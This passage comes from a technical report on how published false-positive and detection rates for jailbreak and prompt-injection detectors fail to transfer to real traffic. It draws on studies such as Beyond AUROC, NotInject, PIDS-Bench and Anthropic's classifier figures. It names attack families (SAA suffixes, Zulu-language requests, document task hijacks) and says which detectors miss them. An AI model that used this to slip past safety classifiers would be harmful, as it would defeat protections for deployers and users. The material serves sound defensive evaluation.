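Strict targets are more fragile. Suppose the calibration scores follow a bell curve, and the users' scores follow the same curve shifted upwards by half a standard deviation or by a whole one:

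| Target rate | Realised rate, shift of half a standard deviation | Realised rate, shift of one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

The larger shift multiplies a 5% rate by about five, but a 0.1% rate by about 18. These factors are only illustrative, because real scores rarely follow a bell curve. Still, a very low published rate does not show that the rate will hold elsewhere.

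### From curated prompts to chatbot users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues measured this effect for jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals instead of only the text. They tested four:

- MTK compares a prompt's representation in each layer of the model with those of known harmless and harmful prompts.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change if it trained on the prompt.
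- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations.

They also included a baseline that measures perplexity, or how improbable the wording is under a language model. They ran all five on four open chat models, for 20 combinations.

For each combination, they set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then kept the threshold fixed and ran the detectors on harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, 500 from the ToxicChat dataset and 500 from WildChat. These are the realised false-positive rates on ToxicChat:

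| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity baseline | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's false-positive rate was 2.3 to 5.4 times its target, although it stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%, but it caught only 3.7% of the attacks.

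Some of the excess could be due to chance, because 200 prompts give only a rough estimate of the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push the realised rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that. The 6.8% rate and the two 7.8% rates fall below that level, so they are not good evidence of a shift.

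The size of the calibration set does not explain the result either. When they calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set, its false-positive rate was still lower than with the Dolly threshold. They also removed the WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak wording, in case unlabelled attacks had inflated the rate, but this made little difference.

Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, this is partly because both detectors use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which the calibration prompts resembled. A vendor who draws training and calibration texts from the same source creates the same problem. But this resemblance can't be the whole explanation, since the perplexity baseline uses no such examples and its false-positive rate still exceeded 12% on all four models.

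Recalibrating on about 1,000 real users' prompts from ToxicChat largely corrected the false-positive rate. On separate ToxicChat prompts, MTK's actual rate was between 3.2% and 5.4%. With a target of 1%, the 20 combinations had actual rates between 0.4% and 2.0%, or two to ten of the 500 prompts. Thresholds set on ToxicChat also worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat likewise worked better on ToxicChat, although neither transferred exactly.

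Replacing the Dolly threshold with the ToxicChat one sharply reduced detection rates, which are averaged here over twelve attack families with very different results. MTK's detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The linear probe's rate on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. A deployer who reads "5% false positives, 96.5% detection" in a table based on curated prompts could therefore get either figure on real traffic, but not both.

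These effects may differ in size for the text classifiers that most vendors sell, because the study tested research detectors on fairly small open models. ToxicChat and WildChat are also imperfect substitutes for real traffic, and WildChat's "harmless" labels come from automatic tools. A deployer should treat a rate measured on curated instructions as a rough lower estimate until it has tested the threshold on its own users' prompts, but I would not multiply every vendor's rate by five.

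### Harmless texts that resemble attacks

Hard benign texts test the false-positive rate more deliberately. The best-known collection for prompt injection is NotInject, which Li and Liu built to find out whether detectors react to individual words. They ranked words by frequency in a set of injections and in a set of harmless prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher among the injections, such as "ignore". An LLM and three people with security expertise removed the irrelevant ones. The LLM then wrote harmless sentences that each contained one, two or three of the 113 remaining trigger words. After checks by the LLM and by hand, this gave 339 sentences, 113 for each number of trigger words.

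Li and Liu report accuracy, which on purely harmless texts is 100% minus the false-positive rate. Converted, some of their results are:

| Classifier | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
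| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

ProtectAI v2 flags harmless sentences that contain trigger words three times as often as other harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 flags almost none of them, but it is a general content classifier and misses more than 70% of the attacks, so its low false-positive rate is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts.

InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector, is the only one besides Llama Guard 3 that does better on NotInject than on the other harmless prompts. To train it, they identified single words that an early version mistook for attacks and had the same LLM write 1,000 harmless sentences around them. None of these sentences came from NotInject, but NotInject was built in nearly the same way. The 12.7% therefore shows that the training worked on sentences of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about harmless text that people write.

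Newer classifiers have much lower false-positive rates on NotInject, though some still react to trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that IBM's Granite guard flags 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flags none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, but that 3.5% is only four sentences, so the exact rate is uncertain. These models also screen for harmful content in general, so their rates are weak evidence about detectors trained specifically on injections.

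How much harder these texts are depends on the classifier. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares how often guards block harmful prompts with how often they block harmless ones. One text-only guard blocks harmful prompts 87 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless prompts, but only 22 points more often than hard harmless ones, so its false-positive rate is 65 points higher on the hard prompts. For another text-only guard, the increase is nine points. A deployer therefore cannot add a standard allowance for difficult texts to the ordinary false-positive rate.

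### Why a higher threshold or more training may not help

*PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark by Shire and Kim, includes harmless texts from two sources. They got 872 by filtering three public collections for prompts about security, system prompts, instructions and related topics. They wrote the other 600 themselves, in categories such as security education, attack analysis and fiction. In a blind check of 200 texts, two annotators agreed on 199 about whether the text was harmless, so labelling errors cannot explain false-positive rates of 30% or more.

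Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the benchmark's training data. Two are fine-tuned language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and the third is a simpler model that weighs words and word pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, their results were:

| Detector | F1 on test data | FPR on test data | FPR on hard benign texts from public collections | FPR on hard benign texts written for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
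| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-based model | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

DeBERTa has an F1 above 0.98 and flags about one in 80 ordinary harmless texts, but it flags nearly a third of the security-related prompts from public collections. Vocabulary seems to explain much of this gap. A simple keyword filter caught 3.5% of the attacks in the test data but flagged 22.9% of the hard benign texts. The word-based model gave an attack probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

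Raising the threshold may not lower the false-positive rate enough. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for each model, with five training runs, and looked for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and flagged at most 10% of the hard benign texts from public collections. No threshold met both conditions in any run. With F1 held at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false-positive rates on these texts were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-based model. The threshold that maximised F1 varied widely between training runs of the two language models.

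In the DeBERTa run examined, 62.8% of all hard benign texts scored 0.1 or less, and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. Only 5.1% scored in between, so moving the threshold through the middle of the range hardly changed the false-positive rate.

The threshold could still be useful. The condition on F1 applies to a test set in which 53% of the texts are attacks, and a deployer who sees few attacks might accept more misses. When Shire and Kim used the hard benign labels to pick the threshold, they got DistilBERT's false-positive rate on the whole hard benign set down to 10%, and even to 5%, while it still caught 78.9% of the attacks. That result is a best case, because no deployer could know such labels in advance when choosing a threshold.

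They also tried a different remedy, hard-negative training, which adds hard benign texts to the training data with the label "harmless". They added 419 texts in the style of their own hard benign ones and retrained both language models:

| Hard benign texts | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
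| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| All | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |

The training nearly eliminated false alarms on texts that resembled the additions, but it left DeBERTa's rate on the public collections unchanged. DistilBERT's rate there fell by seven points, but the change was not statistically significant across the five training runs. Varying the number of added texts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. Training on texts that match the public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

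The combined rate in the bottom row of that table could easily mislead. A vendor who published only that rate could claim to have halved false alarms on security-related text, even though users who ask real questions about security would see little or no improvement. Before relying on a low false-positive rate on hard benign texts, a deployer should ask whether the test texts came from the same source as the training texts.

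How often DeBERTa flags prompts also varies among the public collections. It flagged 37.0% of the filtered prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M (a collection of chatbot conversations), 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. The Dolly figure comes from only 68 prompts, but the detectors tested by Tehabsim and colleagues also gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts. Instruction-like phrasing explains part of the difference. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the prompts with phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7% of the rest.

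Shire and Kim caution that these rates measure sensitivity to difficult texts and do not predict the false-positive rate in deployment. They selected or wrote every text because it was about security or resembled an attack. To predict the rate in deployment, a deployer would also need to know what share of their traffic consists of such texts.

### What laboratories measure in production

Production traffic avoids the problem of choosing representative texts, but nobody has labelled it. Anthropic has published several figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the original systems, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later one. Their production figures count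 different things:

| System | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype that outside testers attacked (2025) | about 44% | Refused Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved system for chemical weapons (2025) | 0.38 percentage points | Additional refusals compared with Claude without classifiers, in 5,000 random conversations |
| Two-stage system (2026) | 0.05% | Flags in live traffic, without any effect on users |

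The prototype refused 44% of traffic because Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first in its design and thresholds, and they called that rate impractical. The same kind of classifier can therefore be unusable or barely noticeable on the same company's traffic, depending on its design and thresholds.

The 0.38 points are an increase over Claude's own refusals. A flag on a harmless question that Claude would have refused anyway does not count, although it would in a test of the classifier alone. The researchers sampled all traffic, not just harmless conversations, so some of the additional refusals may have been justified. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the earlier system's increase as one in refusals of harmless queries. This assumes requests for help with weapons are very rare, in which case it is a reasonable approximation.

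A 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate is 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's web page about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the increase as not statistically significant, meaning the sample was too small to rule out chance. The classifiers may still have caused extra refusals. If the 0.38-point estimate is right, a million conversations would include 3,800 of them.

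The 0.05% is the share of exchanges flagged, rightly or wrongly, in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers score live traffic but do not block anything. In the notation of the previous section, this flag rate is πd + (1 − π)f, so the false-positive rate f can be at most the flag rate divided by (1 − π). If attacks are rare, that limit is barely above 0.05%, or about 500 false alarms per million exchanges. Calculating it does not require labeling the traffic.

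Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% directly with the earlier 0.38%. The improvement is probably real, but one figure counts all flags and the other counts additional refusals. The newer system also covers more kinds of weapon. Only flags from the final stage count as refusals. In an intermediate version of the system, a less compute-intensive first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. Those first-stage flags used computing time but did not affect users.

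Anthropic's researchers chose their thresholds partly on WildChat. For the system with the 0.38-point increase, they sought the highest detection rate while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of false positives on WildChat's multi-turn conversations. The limits were looser, at 5%, on WildChat's single prompts and on OR-Bench, a set of difficult harmless prompts. The production result stayed below the 0.5-point limit, but this is only weak support for the finding that thresholds transfer better between groups of real users, because one of the other limits may have determined the threshold.

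Even a good production figure applies only to the company that measured it. Most people who use Claude never ask about anything resembling weapons chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry-related queries. A company that offers a chemistry tutor should therefore not rely on the 0.38-point figure. Deployers also can't use these figures to predict the false-positive rate of a prompt-injection detector, which has to judge a much more common kind of text.

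| Harmless texts | Who decides that they are harmless | What a deployer can use the rate for |
|---|---|---|
| Curated prompts (Dolly) | The people who compile the set | A rough lower estimate |
| Hard benign texts (NotInject, PIDS-Bench) | The people who write or select the texts | Finding the topics and wording that cause false alarms |
| Production traffic (Anthropic) | Usually nobody | A forecast for similar users, or an upper limit on false alarms |

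### Questions to ask about a published rate

A deployer should first ask which languages the harmless texts were in and what the false-positive rate was in each. PIDS-Bench contains only English, so its rates can't be used to predict the rate for a service in Spanish. NeuralTrust's 2.3% is an average over nine languages and five industries. If the harmless prompts are spread evenly over the languages, the rate could be 1.3% in eight of them and 10% in the ninth.

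Longer texts give a classifier more chances to make a mistake, as the calculation with 402 windows showed. NotInject consists of short sentences, so a low false-positive rate on it is poor evidence that a tool will have a low rate when scanning contracts. The publisher should state how long the texts were, whether they were single prompts or whole conversations, and whether the rate applies to each segment or to the full document.

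The subject area can change the rate even if the texts have nothing to do with security. Shire and Kim ran two of their detectors on 250 harmless texts from each of four fields, at a threshold of 0.5:

| Field | DistilBERT | Word-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Law | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Code | 2.9% | 0.4% |

The legal texts came from the European Court of Human Rights. DistilBERT's false-positive rate on them had a standard deviation of 19.8 points across training runs, so 25.4% is an imprecise estimate. But a law firm that relied on the medical or financial rate would be unprepared for a rate close to 25.4%. The firm would learn more from a small test on its own documents than from a large average over other fields.

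Deployers who screen tool outputs need to check separately how format affects the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tested 333 hard benign texts, changing only the format. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them when they were wrapped in JSON, a common data format for tool outputs, 79.6% when they were surrounded by other text, and 91.8% when they followed a prefix that looked like a system prompt. Because the texts were already difficult, these rates would be too high for ordinary JSON, but they show that a rate measured on plain prompts may not apply to tool outputs.

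A false-positive rate of zero can also mean that a classifier can't read the input format. When *0%, 45%, or 99%* presented text as images, two text-only guards flagged none of 200 harmless inputs and none of 100 harmful ones, because they never received the content of the images. A deployer should therefore check that a classifier detects attacks in a given format before trusting its low false-positive rate in that format.

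Finally, the deployer should ask what share of the test texts concerned security, and estimate the same share for its own traffic. If h is the share of harmless traffic that is security-related, the overall false-positive rate is:

f = (1 − h) × rate on ordinary texts + h × rate on security-related texts

With DeBERTa's 1.2% on ordinary texts and 31.4% on security-related prompts from public collections, this gives:

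| Security-related share of harmless traffic | Overall false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 16.3% |

At a share of about 4%, the number of false alarms is double what the ordinary rate predicts. A recipe app will probably stay near the top of this table, while an assistant for a company's security team could be near the bottom. The calculation depends on the accuracy of both rates, and the 31.4% comes from texts that Shire and Kim selected by topic. A deployer can get a better estimate by measuring that rate on a few hundred harmless security-related requests from its own logs.

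## Checking which attacks the detection rate was measured on

A detection rate depends on the attacks in the test set, just as a false-positive rate depends on the harmless texts. Most classifiers catch some attack families far more reliably than others, and the headline detection rate averages over them. That average applies to a deployer's traffic only if the traffic contains the attack families in similar proportions.

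### One detector, two attack mixes

For each of the four detectors in the previous section, *Beyond AUROC* covers twelve jailbreak families, and for MTK it gives the detection rate of each. Four of them show how far these rates can differ. AutoDAN and PAIR are automatic methods of generating jailbreaks, SAA attaches a suffix to a request, and Zulu consists of requests in that language. These are MTK's detection rates on Llama 2, with the threshold set on real users' prompts for a false-positive rate of 5%, and the overall rate for two (fictional) attack mixes:

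| | AutoDAN | PAIR | SAA | Zulu | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 93.6% | 76.8% | 11.4% | 3.4% | |
| Share of attacks, mix A | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 81.6% |
| Share of attacks, mix B | 10% | 20% | 35% | 35% | 29.9% |

The overall rate is a weighted average. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the families' shares of the attacks, and d₁, d₂ and so on are their detection rates, then:

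d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Out of 1,000 attacks, MTK would miss 184 with mix A and 701 with mix B. The detector, threshold and number of false alarms are the same in both cases. A publisher could therefore raise the reported detection rate from 30% to 82% by collecting more AutoDAN prompts.

Even with a fixed test set, the average depends on how the publisher weights the attack families. Tehabsim and colleagues weighted the twelve families equally to get the 57.0% quoted for MTK on Llama 2 in the previous section. Pooling all 3,272 prompts instead gives about 51%, because six families have 500 prompts each and the other six have between 19 and 80. Both methods are valid, but neither reflects how often attackers use each family.

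A deployer who has the rates for each family can put its own attack mix into the formula. Few deployers know their mix, and estimating it by counting the families among the flagged texts is badly biased toward the families that the classifier detects best. With mix B, AutoDAN and PAIR make up 30% of the attacks but 83% of the attacks that MTK flags. A deployer who used the mix among flagged attacks would calculate a detection rate of 70%, when the true rate is 30%. Dividing each family's count by its detection rate corrects the bias in principle. But each flagged Zulu prompt would then count as 29 attacks, so the estimate would depend largely on a handful of flags.

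Even without a reliable estimate of the mix of attacks, a deployer can use the rates for individual families as limits. For any mix of these twelve families, MTK's overall detection rate on Llama 2 must lie between 3.4% (Zulu) and 96.3% (a collection of jailbreaks that users have shared online). That range is too wide for a forecast, but a deployer learns more about the risk from it than from the 57.0% figure. The detection rate for a family missing from the test could fall outside this range.

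### When the better detector depends on the mix

The attack mix can also reverse a comparison. On Llama 2, with thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate, the linear probe has an average detection rate of 70.5% and GradSafe has 69.7%. On SAA, however, the linear probe catches 0.2% and GradSafe 81.2%. To see when the order changes, first remove SAA from the two averages. For the linear probe, the average over the other eleven families is (12 × 0.705 − 0.002) ÷ 11 = 76.9%. For GradSafe, it is 68.7%. If s is SAA's share of the attacks and the other families have equal weights, the two detectors are level when:

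0.769 × (1 − s) + 0.002 × s = 0.687 × (1 − s) + 0.812 × s

This gives s ≈ 9%. Twelve equally weighted families put SAA at 8.3%, just below that point, so the linear probe's narrow lead depends on the number of families in the test. The table adds the perplexity baseline, which has a much lower average but catches every SAA prompt:

| SAA's share of attacks | Linear probe | GradSafe | Perplexity baseline |
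|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.9% | 68.7% | 18.4% |
| 8.3% (equal weights) | 70.5% | 69.7% | 25.2% |
| 30% | 53.9% | 72.4% | 42.9% |
| 80% | 15.5% | 78.7% | 83.7% |

A difference of 0.8 points in the averages would mean little even with a fixed mix of attacks, since some families have fewer than 50 prompts. The reversal at higher SAA shares is much more reliable, because it rests on an 81-point gap across 500 prompts. The linear probe and GradSafe have similar realised false-positive rates, at 4.0% and 4.4%. The baseline's is 6.0%, which slightly inflates its detection rate relative to theirs.

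At a stricter false-positive target of 1%, the linear probe's detection rate averages 36.3% and GradSafe's 22.0%. Neither catches any SAA prompts, so GradSafe would not come out ahead whatever the share of SAA. The perplexity baseline still catches all of them and would overtake the linear probe once SAA made up about 23% of the attacks. A deployer who expects many such attacks might do best to run the baseline alongside another detector, although their combined false positives would have to stay within the same limit.

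Classifiers that deployers can download show the same pattern. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard on a large collection of public datasets. Prompt Guard 2 caught all the attempts to extract hidden information but only 36.7% of harmful requests. Llama Guard caught 15.2% of the extraction attempts and 97.4% of the harmful requests. Prompt Guard 2 had a lower false-positive rate (0.4% compared with 3.0%), but that cannot explain why each classifier did much better than the other in one category. A more likely reason is that Llama Guard detects harmful content, while Prompt Guard 2 detects attempts to manipulate a model. An overall detection rate for both kinds of attack would depend mostly on how many of each the test contained.

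### Family rates that change between models and runs

A deployer also needs to know which version of the detector produced the rates. MTK reads the signals of the language model it protects, so its results differ from model to model:

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
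| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |

The 100% detection rate for SAA on Mistral comes from one configuration. MTK compares prompts with 1,600 reference prompts selected using a random seed. When Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 50 seeds, the median detection rate for SAA on Mistral was 30.3%. The rate ranged from 0% to 100%, even when they kept the test prompts fixed and changed only the reference prompts. The average AUROC hardly changed, so a publisher who monitored only that figure would have missed this variation.

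The seeds in MTK's released configuration were also favourable, ranking first of 50 by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about the reason. When a detector has a random component, a rate from a single run is weak evidence of its performance, so a deployer should ask for the spread over several runs.

Tuning a detector to catch one family of attacks can make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA and reset the threshold for 5% false positives. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average over the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average over the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. These are means over three sets of reference prompts,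 so Mistral's starting point differs from the table. If a vendor announces that an update fixes a known weakness, the deployer needs new rates for every family, not just the one the update targeted.

### An AUROC of 0.94 with 11% detection

MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama 2 is 0.942, but at the threshold for 5% false positives it catches only 11.4% of SAA prompts because their scores cluster just below that threshold. OpenAI's check showed a similar mismatch between AUROC and detection rate, probably because many of its scores were tied.

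Suppose there are 1,000 harmless prompts, and every attack scores higher than 942 of them but lower than the other 58. The AUROC is then 0.942. A threshold that flags the 50 highest-scoring harmless prompts catches no attacks, because it lies above all of their scores, but lowering it to flag 60 harmless prompts catches every attack.

MTK's real scores come close to this example. When the realised false-positive rate rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is 11 more false alarms on the 500 harmless test prompts, the detection rate for SAA jumps from 11.4% to 100%. The AUROC is still 0.942 because detection is complete to the right of 7.6% on the ROC curve, and that part alone contributes 0.924 to the area. If the scores weren't clustered, and those of attacks and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with the same AUROC would catch about 73% of attacks at a false-positive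 rate of 5.4%.

Whether a deployer should accept the extra 2.2 points of false positives depends partly on how many of the attacks are SAA. In a million requests with 1,000 attacks, those points amount to about 22,000 more false alarms. If all the attacks were SAA, the detector would catch 886 more of them, with about 25 extra false alarms for each. If only 5% were SAA, there would be about 500 extra false alarms for each additional SAA attack caught, though the lower threshold would also catch some attacks from other families.

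Because the threshold is so close to the cluster, a slightly different calibration set could also move it past the cluster and change the published rate from 11% to 100%, or the reverse. On Llama 3, by contrast, MTK misses nearly all SAA prompts despite an AUROC of 0.918. Tehabsim and colleagues describe this as a stable miss that sampling variation in the threshold would not change.

A family's detection rate can rest on little evidence, even with many prompts, if the prompts are too similar. The 500 SAA prompts all make essentially the same request with different suffixes, so a detector might have missed them because of that one request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a second set with 850 different requests. MTK detected 11.2% of these on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3, so the weakness extends beyond the original request.

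The same problem occurs with attacks other than SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20% at the 5% target. Eleven of the 16 combinations of detector and model (leaving out the perplexity baseline) had at least one such family, and nine still did when SAA was excluded. A different problem arises when the detector ranks the attacks badly. The linear probe's AUROC for SAA on Llama 3 is only 0.586, so no threshold would give good detection with few false alarms.

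### Missed attacks that score near zero

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released classifiers, ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, on several kinds of attack without changing the thresholds. For each classifier, Biswas chose the threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 1% on 399 harmless standalone prompts. The tests covered five sets of texts. Four contained attacks, and the fifth was NotInject, the collection of harmless sentences with trigger words. The miss rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate, varied enormously:

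| Classifier | Threshold | Direct injections | Scams or misinformation injected into documents | Task hijacks injected into documents | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.028 | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 13.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.004 | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 1.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.021 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 8.3% |

A task hijack is an injected instruction that makes the model do something other than what the user asked. The instruction may contain nothing harmful. All three classifiers are worst at detecting task hijacks and best at detecting jailbreaks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, a vendor could publish a detection rate of 99% or 31% at the same threshold, depending on which type of attack it tested.

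The jailbreak column somewhat overstates how well the two Prompt Guard 2 models detect attacks at a low false-positive rate. At the same thresholds, the larger model flagged 16.6% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak dataset and the smaller flagged 19.6%, far above the 1% target. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.3%, so its miss rate of 13.6% better reflects detection at a low false-positive rate. The direct injections come from the same collection as the harmless prompts used for calibration, so the 1% false-positive rate holds there for all three models. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 53.2% of the direct injections, compared with 2.5% of attacks at the same false-positive rate on Meta's private benchmark.

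The missed attacks had an average score of about 0.01 or lower in every group large enough to assess, rather than scoring just below the threshold. Biswas describes these as near-certain misses, but the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack that scored low enough to be missed would look like a near-certain miss. Still, a deployer who sends uncertain texts to a reviewer would not catch these attacks, because their scores look like those of harmless texts.

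Lowering the threshold seems the natural remedy, but many harmless documents have scores in the same range. The next table shows what the original thresholds did to the hijacks and to 778 harmless documents, followed by the result of setting a new threshold for 1% false positives on those documents:

| Classifier | AUROC | Harmless documents flagged, original threshold | Hijacks caught, original threshold | Hijacks caught at 1% FPR on documents |
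|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.424 | 39.7% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.625 | 14.5% | 30.7% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.585 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI v2 flags a larger share of the harmless documents than of the hijacked ones. Flagging 39.7% of all documents at random would catch more attacks. The classifier's AUROC is below 0.5 because harmless documents tend to score higher than hijacked ones. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but would also flag well over 40% of harmless documents. To reduce the false-positive rate to 1%, Biswas had to raise the threshold almost to the maximum score, and the classifier then missed nearly all the attacks.

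A fourth detector in the study shows when a lower threshold might work. It asks an LLM, Qwen2.5-7B, whether a text contains a prompt injection and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. At its original threshold it missed 80.5% of the hijacks, but it flagged only about 0.1% of the harmless documents and had an AUROC of 0.909, so lowering the threshold could catch more attacks. Biswas concludes that only the threshold is at fault. That may be too optimistic, because MTK's result on SAA shows that a detector can have an even higher AUROC and still catch very few attacks at a strict false-positive rate. Plotting the scores of the attacks and the harmless documents together would settle whether the threshold is the only problem.

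The results on documents come from a single collection, BIPIA, with 150 hijacks and 60 injections of harmful content. The texts had at most 206 tokens, so the classifiers can't have cut off the injected instruction before reading it, but the results don't show how they perform on long documents. *When Benchmarks Lie* also reports low detection of injections in outside material. Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard and an LLM used as a judge caught between 7% and 37% of these indirect attacks. The paper's benchmark also includes BIPIA, so the two results are not fully independent.

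### Attacks from datasets the classifier has not seen

Vendors and researchers usually split a collection of texts into training and test sets. The test texts are new to the classifier, but they come from the same datasets as the training texts and resemble them in format, length and topic. If one dataset contains only attacks and another contains only business emails, a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a text came from.

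Fomin measured how much AUROC drops when a classifier is tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The classifiers were linear probes on the internal signals of language models, and the data came from 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts. In the usual test, which mixes all the datasets before splitting them into training and test sets, the probe for Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead trained it on 17 datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the AUROC was 0.912, or 8.4 points lower. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

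Part of the drop may be an artefact of the method. Each omitted dataset gets its scores from a differently trained probe, and the AUROC pools these scores as if they were on one scale. The accuracy on individual datasets, at a threshold of 0.5, avoids that problem:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
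| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Mosscap contains only attacks, so accuracy on it is the detection rate. The share of missed attacks rises from 0.5% to 20.6%. Enron contains only harmless emails, and its false-positive rate rises from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 15 points.

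The losses vary too much for a deployer to simply subtract a standard 8.4 points from a published figure. They also depend on the underlying model. The probe for Llama 3.1 caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injected tool outputs that it had not trained on, while the probe for a small Qwen model caught none.

A classifier can clearly recognise which dataset a text comes from, since one trained to do so was right 96.6% of the time. It is less clear whether this causes the drop. In one version of the classifier, Fomin identified 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. The drop also occurs in datasets that contain both attacks and harmless texts, where recognising the source helps less.

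The classifiers in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* show a similar decline at a fixed false-positive rate. The study trained several detectors on 694 texts from three public datasets. It tested them on other texts from these datasets and on three collections from elsewhere. It also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that uses ProtectAI v2, without retraining it. These are the detection rates at 5% false positives:

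| Detector | Same datasets | Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 95.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| DeBERTa | 94.5% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| Word-based model | 62.5% | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
| LLM Guard | 27.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

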